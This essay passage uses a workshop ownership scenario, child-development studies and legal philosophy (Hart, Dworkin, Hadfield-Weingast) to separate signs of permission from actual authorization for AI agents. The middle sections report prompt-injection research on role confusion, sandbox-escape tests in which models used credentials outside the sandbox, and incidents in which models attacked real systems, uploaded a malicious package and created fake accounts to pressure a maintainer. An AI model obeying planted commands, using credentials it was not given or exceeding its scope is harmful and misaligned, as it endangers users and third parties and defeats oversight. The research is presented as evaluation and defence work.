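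These five-year-olds treated the yard as evidence of who owned the ball, and they discounted it once they knew why the ball was there. Friedman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about first possession. Their two experiments, the first with 85 children aged three to five, suggest that children treat first possession as a clue to an object's history rather than inferring ownership directly from it.

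A learner that has only the marker can't make this correction. Tan and colleagues' robot guesses who owns an unclaimed object from its position, its color and how recently each person handled it. So somebody would have to claim the ball before the robot could take the dog into account.

### Ability, apparent instruction and authorization

Permission has surface markers as well. They matter more now that AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and using files and accounts, do so much work without supervision. Three conditions are easy to confuse:

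- **Ability:** the agent can do the act, for example because it has a working password.
- **Apparent instruction:** the agent has received text that looks like a request to do the act.
- **Authorization:** someone entitled to authorize the act has done so.

Only authorization is an institutional fact. The assistant that runs the workshop's locks and shared computer could meet these conditions in various combinations:

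| Situation | Able | Apparently instructed | Authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks the assistant to unlock his own plane | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant finds the password to Ana's private folder in an old file | Yes | No | No |
| A web page the assistant is summarizing contains a request to send out Ana's folder | Yes | Yes | No |
| The members vote that the assistant should delete old files, but nobody gives it access | No | Yes | Yes |

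Offices usually give employees passwords only for what they are allowed to open, and most requests that appear to come from the manager do. A record of ordinary office work therefore has the same defect as the 200 disputes. An agent could learn from it that anything it can open is allowed, and make no mistakes until it found a password nobody meant it to have.

### Whether language models know who is speaking

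A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's messages and the web pages it fetches as a single stream of text, with labels marking where each part came from. The labels are supposed to determine which parts can give the model instructions, as a user's message can, and which should only provide information, such as a web page.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models identify the source of a text by its label or by its style. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. A version of the workshop's problem arose here, because in ordinary conversations text labeled as a user's also sounds like a user. A probe trained on such conversations would confuse label with style. They therefore took passages from the web and trained the probe on each passage under five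 different labels. Since the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only how the labels affected the model's internal activity.

They then applied such probes to 200 real conversations in each of four openly available models. When they relabeled users' messages as tool output, which is how a fetched web page arrives, the probes should have given a probability near zero that the text was a user's, but the average for each model was between 76% and 88%. The probability that the text was tool output averaged at most 20% in every model.

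In a closer look at one of the models, text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with a probability of 85% under the correct label, 83% with no label, and 85% under a user's label. Position was also a marker, since text near the start registered most strongly as the developer's instructions, and inserting the label for such instructions later in the text had no effect.

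Agents were also more likely to follow a planted command when this confusion was stronger. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarize a web page containing a planted command to send away a private file. Ye and colleagues grouped the trials by how strongly the command registered as a user's. Agents carried it out in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

Other researchers had found in 2025 that moving an instruction from one labeled source to another often didn't change a model's output. Ye and colleagues point out that output alone can't show whether the model misidentified the source or identified it correctly but gave it the wrong authority. The probes suggest that the four models misidentified the source. These models are medium-sized and much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to the leading models.

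### What agents do with passwords they find

Companies often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. A faulty sandbox lets an agent do things it isn't authorized to do. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on tests that the AI company Anthropic ran in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

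*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Siren has 26 faulty sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The agent gets a routine task, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The task may be urgent or involve a search, but the instructions never include an order to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it.

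Siren distinguishes between trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorization. Mythos 5 used what was outside without reasonable authorization in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in only 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios, though they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32%. Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models improved, but training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

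Attempts to reach outside the sandbox also fell by 68 to 96% when the instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting faults in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it ran. With all of these measures in place, misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

### Mistaking the marker or disregarding the fact

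An agent that uses a password it found may have assumed that a working password meant it had permission, or it may have recognized that it had no permission and used the password anyway. Training on more cases in which having a password and having permission don't coincide should help an agent that confuses the two, but an agent that already distinguishes them needs a different remedy.

The best evidence comes from four accidents that Anthropic investigated, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Its instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise and stated that it had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left it connected.

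One of the models, Opus 4.7, recognized that it was attacking a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network and the company had the same name as the fictional target. In a properly sealed exercise, a model is normally allowed to attack anything it can reach, so reachability would usually be a good sign of permission. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The attack looks mostly like a mistake, though a reckless one because the model almost never questioned its assumption.

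Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain as a mistake. It uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to this plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. With that evidence, Mythos 5 stated that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, much as before. If a false belief had been the whole explanation, its behavior should have changed along with its statements.

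A separate incident supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

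Mythos 5 did respond to direct statements of fact. In replays where Anthropic inserted a statement that a host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. Context also affected how it interpreted evidence. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized signs of a real system in the results of only about 1% of its actions.

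Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Similarly, a person leaving in the rain might decide that the black umbrella in the stand is probably theirs. They may sincerely believe it, but they would have looked more closely on a dry day. This behavior falls between a mistake and disregard, because the agent has the evidence it needs but its pursuit of the task keeps it from drawing the right conclusion.

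A further experiment shows that having the relevant information isn't enough. Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier, though it was still in context. Siren's clear instructions may work partly by telling agents something they don't know and partly by reminding them of a limit they already know, and the drop in attempts doesn't show how much each contributes.

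A better test would keep the sign of permission the same and change only whether the agent has permission. Researchers could give an agent the same working password in two versions of a task, with a note in which the owner either lends it the password or refuses to. If the agent behaved differently in the two versions, it would be responding to authorization. If it used the password in both, researchers would still need to know whether it had registered the refusal.

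Researchers could ask the agent, but its answer may depend on how they ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. Researchers could also look for the refusal inside the model, using a probe like the one Ye and colleagues built for labels. If the probe detected "refused" while the agent was using the password, that would be strong evidence that the agent was disregarding the refusal. Anthropic's internal analyses found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state.

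In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

On the present evidence, the models that Ye and colleagues tested confuse the source of a text with its style, and Opus 4.7 mostly misjudged what it was allowed to attack. A mistake can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior, because it kept going in many cases where it had acknowledged the relevant fact.

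### People rely on markers too

It may seem unfair to hold machines to a standard that people don't meet, since nobody in the workshop checks the register before picking up a tool with their own name on it. Property law also gives weight to possession. In *First Possession Beyond the Law*, Friedman and Neary explain that the first possessor of an object has the strongest right to it, and that earlier possessors have stronger rights than later ones. They argue that ordinary people, including young children, reason in much the same way. Where the law works like this, first possession helps create the right as well as marking it, but the law builds on a sign that people already found useful.

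Relying on markers is usually sensible, and an assistant that demanded proof of ownership for every chisel would be a nuisance. If the paint correctly shows the owner of 99 of every 100 tools, a member who goes by it will rarely take the wrong one, and when that happens the owner will soon point out the mistake.

But a marker that is reliable in general can be very unreliable when an agent uses it. Suppose 1,000 passwords work on the workshop's computer. The members have given the assistant 990 of them, and the other ten are in old files. A password picked at random is authorized 99% of the time. But an assistant that searches only when its own passwords don't help will find the other ten, none of which is authorized. Siren's scenarios put agents in much the same position, since the agent has a task to finish and doesn't have permission to use the file or credential that would help.

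Markers also become less reliable when someone benefits from faking them. Members have little reason to paint false names on one another's clamps, but a bicycle thief has a reason to repaint the frame. Someone can easily write a web page in the style of a user's request, and a model that relies on style to recognize user requests gives the page's author some of the user's authority.

People can often tell when a marker has stopped being informative because they know how it came about, as the five-year-olds did when the dog brought in the ball. An agent that finds a password could similarly look for a record of who issued it, to whom and for what purpose. The fact that the password works doesn't help answer these questions, because it would also work for a thief.

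## What a ruling by a recognized adjudicator settles

An agent that finds a password can look up who issued it, but people may disagree about whether that person was entitled to issue it. They then need someone whose decision they will all accept. Suppose the workshop's members appoint a panel of three to rule on such disputes and agree that nobody can appeal.

Before the panel considers the plane that Ana sold to Ben, Gita bets that Ben will win, and Hal, who knows the register better than anyone, tells Ana that the plane is Ben's. If the panel then named Ana as the owner, Gita would lose the bet, but Hal might still be right, because Hal was applying the members' rule rather than predicting the panel's decision. A ruling for Ben would allow him to take the plane home and require Ana to leave it alone. A correct prediction or an excellent expert opinion would not have that effect, because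 Ana could keep disputing it.

### A scorer who can be wrong

Hart (1961) compares judges to scorers to explain what a final decision does, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. People can play a competitive game without an official scorer, as long as they mostly agree when they apply the scoring rule. If they appoint a scorer whose decisions are final, they settle disputes faster, and the players' opinions about the score no longer affect the result. But the scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A drunk or careless scorer may record a run when the batsman never moved. The run counts, but recording it was a mistake. The players could allow appeals to a higher official, but appeals have to end somewhere, and whoever hears the last one can make mistakes too.

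The scorer's ruling is therefore final but not infallible. Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. That scorer could never be mistaken, because no other rule would determine the correct score, and the players could only predict the score. Hart uses the contrast to argue against the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

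A learner could easily confuse the two kinds of game. Suppose the panel goes by the register in 100 disputes but misreads it in three. The register rule fits 97 of the rulings, while "a tool belongs to whoever the panel names" fits all 100. A learner looking for the best fit would choose the second rule, which is wrong. People's reactions provide evidence against that rule. If members complain that the panel read the wrong line, and the panel is embarrassed to see the entry, they are all treating the register as a standard that the panel failed to meet. Hart treats such criticism as a sign that people accept a rule, but a list of verdicts does not include it.

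### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

The panel's three mistaken rulings were wrong because the register covers tools. It is less clear what could make a ruling on Chen's design file wrong, and Hart and Dworkin give different answers.

Hart held that a rule can't settle a case its makers never considered, as in his example of the toy car in the park. A judge in such a case has to choose between competing interests, and the choice adds to the law. The judge should still be able to defend the new case as similar enough to the plain ones in relevant respects. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, quotes Hart's later phrase for this power, a "limited law-creating discretion". No answer is legally correct until the judge has chosen. Hart says that a lawyer asked about the law can often give only a guarded prediction of what the courts will do.

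Dworkin attacked this view in 1967. *The “Hart-Dworkin” Debate* (Shapiro, 2007) explains that he distinguished rules, which decide every case they apply to, from principles, which have weight and can conflict. One of his examples was *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), in which a person injured by a defective car sued its maker despite a signed waiver of liability. The court could find no explicit rule that allowed it to ignore the waiver. It ruled against the carmaker anyway, citing principles such as the special obligation of carmakers toward the public, which it thought outweighed freedom of contract. Dworkin concluded that the law still binds judges when no rule decides a case, and that they must then find the answer its principles best support.

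Dworkin also distinguished three senses of "discretion". A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol has discretion only in the sense that he must use judgment to follow the order. An official whose decision nobody can review has discretion in the sense of having the last word. A sergeant who may pick any five men has what Dworkin called strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for the choice. Dworkin accepted that judges must use judgment and sometimes have the last word, but he denied that they have strong discretion. He and Hart could therefore agree that a final ruling may be wrong. They disagreed about whether a ruling can be legally wrong in a hard case, where the rules don't settle the answer.

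Shiner replies that the sergeant is a poor model for Hart's judges because a sergeant takes orders from a lieutenant, while Hart was mostly concerned with courts whose precedents guide later courts at the same level. Shiner adds that Hart invited the criticism by writing about gaps in the law and areas left open. When Hart died, he left an unfinished reply to Dworkin, which was published in 1994 (Stavropoulos 2017, *The Debate That Never Was*). In that reply, Hart admitted that he should have said more about principles that carry weight without being conclusive, but denied having claimed that law consists only of all-or-nothing rules.

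The disagreement affects how one describes the past. Suppose Dana sold a hundred copies of the template last month and the panel now awards the file to Chen:

| | Hart's view | Dworkin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Owner before the ruling | None, if the practice left the case open | Chen, if the ruling is right |
| The panel's task | To make a defensible choice | To find the answer the principles support |
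| A ruling for Dana instead | Also open to the panel, if it could defend it | A mistake, if the file was Chen's |
| Dana's earlier sales | Wrongful only if the ruling applies to the past | Already a wrong to Chen |

Dworkin's account matches the way judges usually write. Hart acknowledged that English courts often deny making law and say they are finding it. But Dworkin's view requires a fact about how much each principle weighs. The workshop's members may believe both that people should control what they make and that everyone may use anything on the shared computer. Their past behavior need not show which belief should prevail for a template. Dworkin could reply that weighing the principles takes moral judgment as well as a record of behavior.

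Shapiro says the debate centers on whether social facts alone ultimately determine the law or moral facts do too. He argues that social facts alone do, because law guides people by settling moral and political questions, and it could not do that if they had to reopen those questions to find out what the law was. The argument is persuasive for the plane, where a register exists partly so that members needn't discuss who deserves what. It is less persuasive for the file, because the members have not yet settled anything that a moral argument could reopen.

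### Rulings without enforcement

The panel has no police, so it isn't obvious why its rulings would change anyone's behavior. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, offer an explanation based on their 2012 model. In the model, two buyers repeatedly pay one seller in advance, and the seller sometimes has a chance to save money by not doing the job properly for one of them.

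Suppose the goods are timber. Each buyer pays 10 for a delivery, which costs the seller 6 to supply and is worth 15 to the buyer, or nothing if the seller cheats. Buyers can punish the seller only by refusing to buy in the next period, which costs the seller 4 in profit for each buyer who refuses. If the seller values next period's money at 90% of today's, a boycott by one buyer costs the seller 3.6 and a boycott by both costs 7.2. Cheating saves the seller 6, so only a joint boycott deters it.

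The buyers have trouble organizing a boycott because each has a private view of what counts as cheating. A delivery two days late might ruin a buyer who keeps no stock but hardly matter to the other. Neither the seller nor the other buyer can know this in advance. Buyers can't solve the problem by announcing their grievances, because the seller can't avoid a wrong it couldn't predict.

Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution, such as village elders or a merchants' guild, that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not. It has no power to enforce anything. The sequence in each period is as follows:

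1. The buyers pay, and the seller decides whether to cut costs.
2. Everyone sees what the seller did. A buyer who privately considers it wrongful complains.
3. The institution announces whether the act was wrongful.
4. If it was, both buyers refuse to buy in the next period.

Boycotting costs the buyers money, neither cares what happens to the other, and refusing to buy doesn't undo the loss once the seller has cheated. Each buyer joins anyway, to preserve the others' belief that boycotts will happen. A buyer who didn't join would reveal that the institution's decisions no longer served that buyer well enough to be worth supporting. The other buyer and the seller would then stop expecting joint boycotts, and the seller would cheat at every opportunity.

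How closely the institution must agree with a buyer follows from the model's assumptions. Let V be the value of the goods, P the price, θ the chance in each period that the seller can wrong this buyer, and δ the weight the buyer gives to the next period compared with this one. Let r be the share of the acts this buyer considers wrongful that the institution also classifies as wrongful. If one boycott would secure deterrence from then on, it is worthwhile when

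δ/(1 − δ) × θrV ≥ (1 − θ)V − P

The right-hand side is the profit the buyer gives up by not buying for one period. The left-hand side is the value of preventing all the later wrongs the boycott would stop. With the timber prices above, θ at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, the condition becomes 13.5r ≥ 3.5, so r must be at least about 0.26. A buyer can therefore have good reason to support an institution that overlooks nearly three quarters of what the buyer considers wrong. The required share rises if the other buyer might drop out.

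This helps to explain why communities want rulings to be general, stable and open to argument. Buyers' circumstances vary in ways the institution can't list in advance, so buyers need rulings general enough to show how it would probably treat new cases. They also need rulings to be stable, because a buyer who joins a boycott gives something up now to benefit from future rulings, and would gain little if the classification kept changing. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that openness gives buyers with unusual needs more confidence that the institution will recognize wrongs done to them, because they can explain those needs when a dispute arises.

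The institution only has to cover the people whose participation makes the punishment work, so it doesn't have to be fair to everyone. If a third buyer's help is unnecessary, the other two can sustain a system that ignores every injury to that buyer.

Hadfield and Weingast proved that such an equilibrium can exist. Their proof doesn't show how a community would reach one, and in 2014 they wrote that they could not yet explain how to build legal order where there is none. They also assume that everyone draws the same conclusion from past rulings about how the institution would classify any new act. The workshop's members can't rely on that. If two buyers read the record differently and one doesn't boycott, that buyer may have given up on the institution or may just think the act was allowed. Hadfield and Weingast expect the arrangement to fail if there is too much of this ambiguity, but they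 did not work out the limit.

### The regress about adjudicators

In the model, everybody already knows whose rulings count. In a real community, this is set by another conventional rule, which a newcomer has to learn from finite behavior. If the members have complied with 100 rulings by the panel, all about tools, their compliance fits the rule that the panel's rulings are final. It also fits the rule that they are final only for tools, and the rule that they are final unless most members object. A second panel could rule on the first one's authority, but a newcomer would then face the same problem with the second panel's authority.

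A ruling also needs interpretation. If the panel announces that the file is Chen's, Dana may wonder whether the ruling covers paper copies printed last month. The panel could publish instructions for reading its rulings, but Hart points out that rules of interpretation also use general words that people have to interpret.

Hart's answer to the regress about authority is the rule of recognition, the rule by which officials identify what counts as law. In the chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he illustrates it by asking why a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid. A minister's order authorized the by-law, a statute authorized the minister to make the order, and the statute is valid because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The chain stops at this last rule. Hart compares asking whether it is valid to asking whether the metre bar in Paris, the standard for all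 measurements in metres, is correct.

The rule of recognition exists because judges and other officials use it and criticize colleagues who don't. Gardner, in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)*, adds that the rule is always customary, and that officials gradually change it while thinking they are only applying it. The editors of a later edition of Hart's book point out that this seems circular, like the problem about membership, because the practice of officials determines what the law is, but the law determines who is an official.

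Hart ends the regress in a practice, so the members don't need an endless series of panels. This doesn't remove underdetermination, because the practice is also finite. But the members need to agree about the panel's authority only in disputes that actually arise, and they can ask the panel to clarify an unclear ruling. A ruling such as "Ben may take this plane home tonight" also leaves much less to interpret than a general rule about tools. Hart makes a similar point about legal systems, which can survive doubts about any rule as long as not every rule is in doubt at every point.

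### Where recognition fails

Officials may stop agreeing about which body has the last word. Hart's example is South Africa in the 1950s, where the legislature claimed wider powers than the courts accepted. When the courts struck down its measures, the legislature created a special court to hear appeals from those decisions. The special court reversed them, and the ordinary courts then declared the special court's judgments void. If the government had not eventually given up this method, each side could have kept overruling the other indefinitely. Most legal business was unaffected because it did not depend on the disputed powers. But on the disputed questions, officials shared no practice from which anyone could have learned whose ruling was final.

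A court can also keep its position and abandon the rules it is supposed to apply. Hart considers what would happen if judges used the finality of their decisions to ignore even the clearest Acts of Parliament. In the workshop, Dana's friends might take over the panel and award every disputed tool to one another. Their first few rulings would be final and plainly wrong. If they carried on, the members might stop obeying the panel, or they might keep obeying it, in which case a workshop version of scorer's discretion would eventually replace the register rule. Hart gives no exact point at which this happens, and there probably isn't one. He insists that the possibility of such a takeover doesn't show that existing courts already decide as they please.

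The rule of recognition gives least guidance when a body rules on its own powers. In *Rex v. Taylor* (1950), England's Court of Criminal Appeal held that it was not bound by its own precedents on matters affecting personal liberty. According to Hart, its authority to decide this might have seemed entirely open beforehand. The court gained that authority because later courts followed the ruling. Hart wrote of such cases that "all that succeeds is success". Lawyers may say afterward that the court always had the power, but he thought this could be a pious fiction.

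Hart found similar openness in the powers of Parliament. English courts accept that Parliament can't pass a law that no later Parliament may repeal. Hart imagined a statute that sets a minimum wage for engineers and provides that no later bill on their pay takes effect unless their union agrees. Lawyers could argue that this only changes the procedure for making law, or that it is a forbidden attempt to bind later Parliaments. If a court decided the matter and officials accepted its decision, the question would from then on have an answer that no one could have found by studying the earlier cases.

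### The next case

Suppose the panel works properly, everyone accepts its authority, and it awards the template to Chen. Dana has to stop selling copies, even if Dana still thinks the panel got it wrong. The following week, Fay traces the template, changes the curve of the leg and saves the result as a new file. If the panel ruled for Chen because Chen designed the leg, the new file may also be Chen's. If it ruled for Chen because Chen did the drawing, the new file is probably Fay's. The ruling fits both reasons, and neither is contrived.

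If the panel had stated its reason, the members would have more evidence about the rule, though how much more would depend on how later panels treated that reason, as the models of precedent showed. Even with a stated reason, according to Hart, no single formulation of the rule behind a precedent is uniquely correct, although lawyers usually agree on one that is good enough for the case in front of them. A legislature can leave just as much open, as the UK Parliament did in its 2025 Act on digital assets.

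A ruling need not affect later cases. Hart points out that a scorer's decisions, unlike a court's, do not serve as precedents. If a scorer wrongly records a run on Saturday, nobody has to count a similar play as a run on Sunday. Whether the panel's rulings bind it in later disputes depends on a further convention, which the members may not have settled when they appointed the panel.

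## When an AI system should ask for a ruling

Suppose the panel has not yet ruled on any files, and Dana asks the workshop's AI assistant to put the template for chair legs on sale. The assistant could decide whether Dana owns the file, or it could ask the panel. A sensible policy is to refer hard cases to whoever is entitled to decide them and, while waiting, to take the action that people can most easily undo. Here the assistant would ask the panel and delay the sale.

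Doing nothing is sometimes harder to undo than acting. If the shared computer will delete old files at midnight, including the template, the assistant should make a copy. Members can't recover the template once it is deleted, whereas they can throw away the copy if they don't need it.

The policy helps only if the assistant can recognize a hard case. Otherwise, it may ask about every chisel or sell Chen's template without asking.

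### Weighing a mistake against a question

A simple test compares the cost of a question with the average cost of doing without one. Let p be the chance that the assistant's own verdict is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. If the panel will answer correctly, the assistant should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose selling the template wrongly would cost $1,000 in refunds and quarrels, and a question takes up $5 of the panel's time. The assistant should then ask whenever p, its probability of being wrong, exceeds 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Lending a chisel to the wrong person might cost only $10, because the owner gets it back the next day. The assistant should then ask only if p exceeds 50%, which never happens if it picks the likelier of two claimants.

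Making an action easier to undo reduces L. If the assistant sold the template but kept the money in a separate account until the panel met, a mistake might cost $100 instead of $1,000, and the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 5%.

The assistant also needs a value for p. Suppose it has predicted the verdict correctly in all 200 disputes over tools. A traditional way to estimate the chance of a first mistake is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives 1/202, or 0.495%. The expected loss is $4.95, so the assistant sells the template without asking.

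If the assistant counted only disputes over files, it would have no successes and no failures, and the same formula would give 1/2. The expected loss would be $500, a hundred times the cost of asking. The two estimates differ because they treat different earlier cases as relevant, and the record doesn't settle which cases are relevant to a file. The estimate of p is therefore least reliable for new kinds of case, where asking is most useful. Even for tools, the assistant would need about 600 randomly chosen disputes without a mistake to be 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.5%.

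The case is indeterminate if nothing the members have accepted covers files. No verdict is wrong yet in that case, so there is nothing for p to measure. If we redefined p as the chance that the panel would disagree with the assistant, then an assistant that was sure the panel would favor Dana would tell Chen that the file was Dana's, although nobody had decided that.

### Asking when the rules disagree

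Another test does not use p. The assistant keeps a list of rules that fit every past case, and it asks for a ruling when they give different verdicts on a new case or when any of them gives no verdict.

If the list contains the register, name and bringer rules, the assistant hands Ana a chisel that she registered, painted her name on and brought in, because all three rules agree that it is hers. It asks for a ruling on the plane that Ana sold to Ben, because the rules disagree, and on the design file, because none of them identifies an owner.

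Under this test, if one rule on the list is correct and the panel's answers follow it, each answer eliminates at least one other rule. An assistant with |H| rules therefore has to ask about at most |H| − 1 disagreements. With three rules the limit is two, though a single ruling for Ben would eliminate both the name rule and the bringer rule.

The test works only because someone has restricted the list of candidate rules. If the list contained every possible assignment of verdicts, the rules would give conflicting verdicts on every unseen case, as the workshop's 1,024 extensions did, and the assistant would ask about every one. Adding just the 2027 rule would make the assistant ask about the first tool borrowed in January 2027, though no member would see a reason to ask.

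A list that is too short causes mistakes that are harder to notice. If Ana and Ben had forgotten to update the register, all three rules would select Ana, and the assistant would hand over the plane without asking. The assistant could also ask whenever a case has a feature missing from the record, such as a sale. But almost every case has some new feature, such as a chisel's green handle, so somebody has to decide which features matter.

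The assistant can combine the two tests by taking p to be the total weight of the rules that disagree with its verdict. If only the 2027 rule disagrees and its weight is one in a million, a $5 question is worth asking only when a mistake would cost more than $5 million. The assistant can then lend a saw without asking, even though it hasn't completely ruled out the 2027 rule. This is probably the best version of the test, but it still gives no weight to a rule that nobody has thought of.

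### What agents learned from a posted rule

Both tests assume that the assistant has someone or something to ask. *Altared Environments* describes an experiment on what happens when learning agents can consult a source of rules. In the simulation, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colors. An agent earns 1 point for eating a berry, or 2 if the berry is its preferred color. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green.

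Planting earns nothing, so each agent has a reason to leave it to the others. Berries ripen faster as the most common color fills more of the field, so the group does best by growing a single color. However, its members prefer different colors.

Agents can punish one another with a "zap" that costs the target 10 points. They take on the color of the berry they last planted, and those that eat without planting may turn grey, so the others can see who is not contributing. The researchers compared three versions of this world:

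| Version | Effect on the agent that zaps | Information about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Free sanctions | None | None |
| Hidden rule | Gains 10 if the target isn't red, loses 10 if it is | None |
| Altar | Gains 10 if the target isn't red, loses 10 if it is | A patch in the middle of the map shows red berries |

An agent that steps on the patch, which the researchers call an altar, stores what the altar shows in a memory slot. At the start of training, no agent has learned that the altar is related to punishment.

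With free sanctions, the agents never settled on a color. With either the hidden rule or the altar, more than 95% of the berries ended up the same color. The agents with the altar did best, even when the researchers left out the points gained or lost by punishing others. They stayed ahead of the hidden-rule group throughout training, and fewer of them ate without planting. They also punished offenders more and more often, while the hidden-rule agents largely stopped punishing anyone.

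The result supports making rules visible, but the altar did much less than an adjudicator does. It displayed the rule, and no agent had to bring it a case that the rule didn't clearly cover. It was also red in every episode, so the agents' training fits both "punish whoever isn't red" and "punish whoever doesn't match the altar". Only a change in the altar's color would show whether the agents had learned to treat it as an authority. The researchers suggest later experiments with altars that change, conflict or give unreliable information.

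The paper uses the experiment to argue that AI researchers should focus less on giving agents fixed values and more on making them "normatively competent". In Hadfield's research agenda, a normatively competent agent can detect social sanctions, work out which acts provoked them and adjust its behavior. More exactly, an agent is competent to within ε if, on average across many communities, it does at most ε worse than an agent that already knows each community's rules. If agents can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished, ε can't be zero. An agent that can ask first can avoid that loss, and the agenda lists finding and consulting authoritative sources among the skills such an agent needs.

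A competent agent might still break rules when nobody is likely to notice. The agenda therefore measures compliance separately from competence, by how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would in an equilibrium where everyone follows the rules.

The agenda also proposes new institutions to answer agents' questions. In one example, an AI agent choosing suppliers for a large retailer sees a message from a local politician who wants the retailer to drop a supplier that opposed the politician's re-election. If a trade association has adopted a standard against giving in to political pressure, the agent could apply it directly. But if the politician's complaint is that the supplier has unfair labor practices, the standard may not settle what to do. The agent could then ask a human jury, or a model that predicts what such a jury would decide.

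### Predicting a ruling and asking for one

A good prediction often makes a ruling unnecessary. If the assistant can tell Hal that the panel will almost certainly award Ben's registered chisel to Ben, Hal may decide not to bring a claim, which saves everyone time.

But a prediction, like Gita's bet on the plane, doesn't change what anyone is entitled to do. No matter how confidently a lawyer had predicted the outcome of the bitcoin ransom case, the insurer would still have needed the court's order.

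Adjudicators may also disagree, as Judges Torres and Rakoff did over crypto-tokens. Before either had ruled, even a sensible predictor might have been able to give only the probability of each ruling.

Asking can also produce information that the record doesn't contain. Chen might show the panel an old message in which Dana called the file "your template". The panel might decide that neither of them should own designs made on the shared computer, a possibility the assistant had not considered. If the question was open, the panel's decision would help create the rule, so an assistant couldn't have found it in earlier cases.

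Replacing the panel with a predictor would also remove the way to correct it. Suppose the predictor wrongly awards every file to whoever was logged in. If nobody takes these cases to the panel, next year's record will consist of the predictor's own verdicts, and the predictor will appear to make no mistakes when checked against that record.

To guard against this, Hadfield's agenda includes regularly checking the predictions against real cases put to a jury. The choice of cases matters. Suppose a predictor answers 1,000 questions, including ten about files, and gets all ten of those wrong. If the jury reviews 50 questions chosen at random, there is about a 60% chance that it will see none of the ten. Sending the jury every question about a new kind of thing would be better, but that again requires some way to recognize a new kind of thing.

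A language model acting as a judge also has a problem if its verdict depends on the wording of the question, because Dana could rephrase the request until the model gave the desired answer. Some of Mishra and colleagues' models learned to favor option A, so a judging model might likewise favor whichever claimant was listed first. Mythos 5's answers about possible harm also varied with how researchers presented the question, though neither experiment involved legal interpretation.

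The workshop could test its assistant by reversing the order of the claimants, changing their names and rewording the facts. If these irrelevant changes alter its verdicts, members shouldn't rely on them even as predictions. Stable verdicts would be more useful, but the assistant can be consistently wrong, and stability would not give it the authority to decide whose file it is.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

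OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, makes a similar distinction between predicting and deciding. Under the October 2026 edition, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model can help users think about what they might want on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of a user's decision as a decision the user has already made.

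Under the same edition, the model should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026). In one example, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks before paying if the bank details have changed. Until the change, the rules "pay this company" and "pay this account" led to the same payment every month. Now they lead to different payments, and following the wrong one could send the money to a thief.

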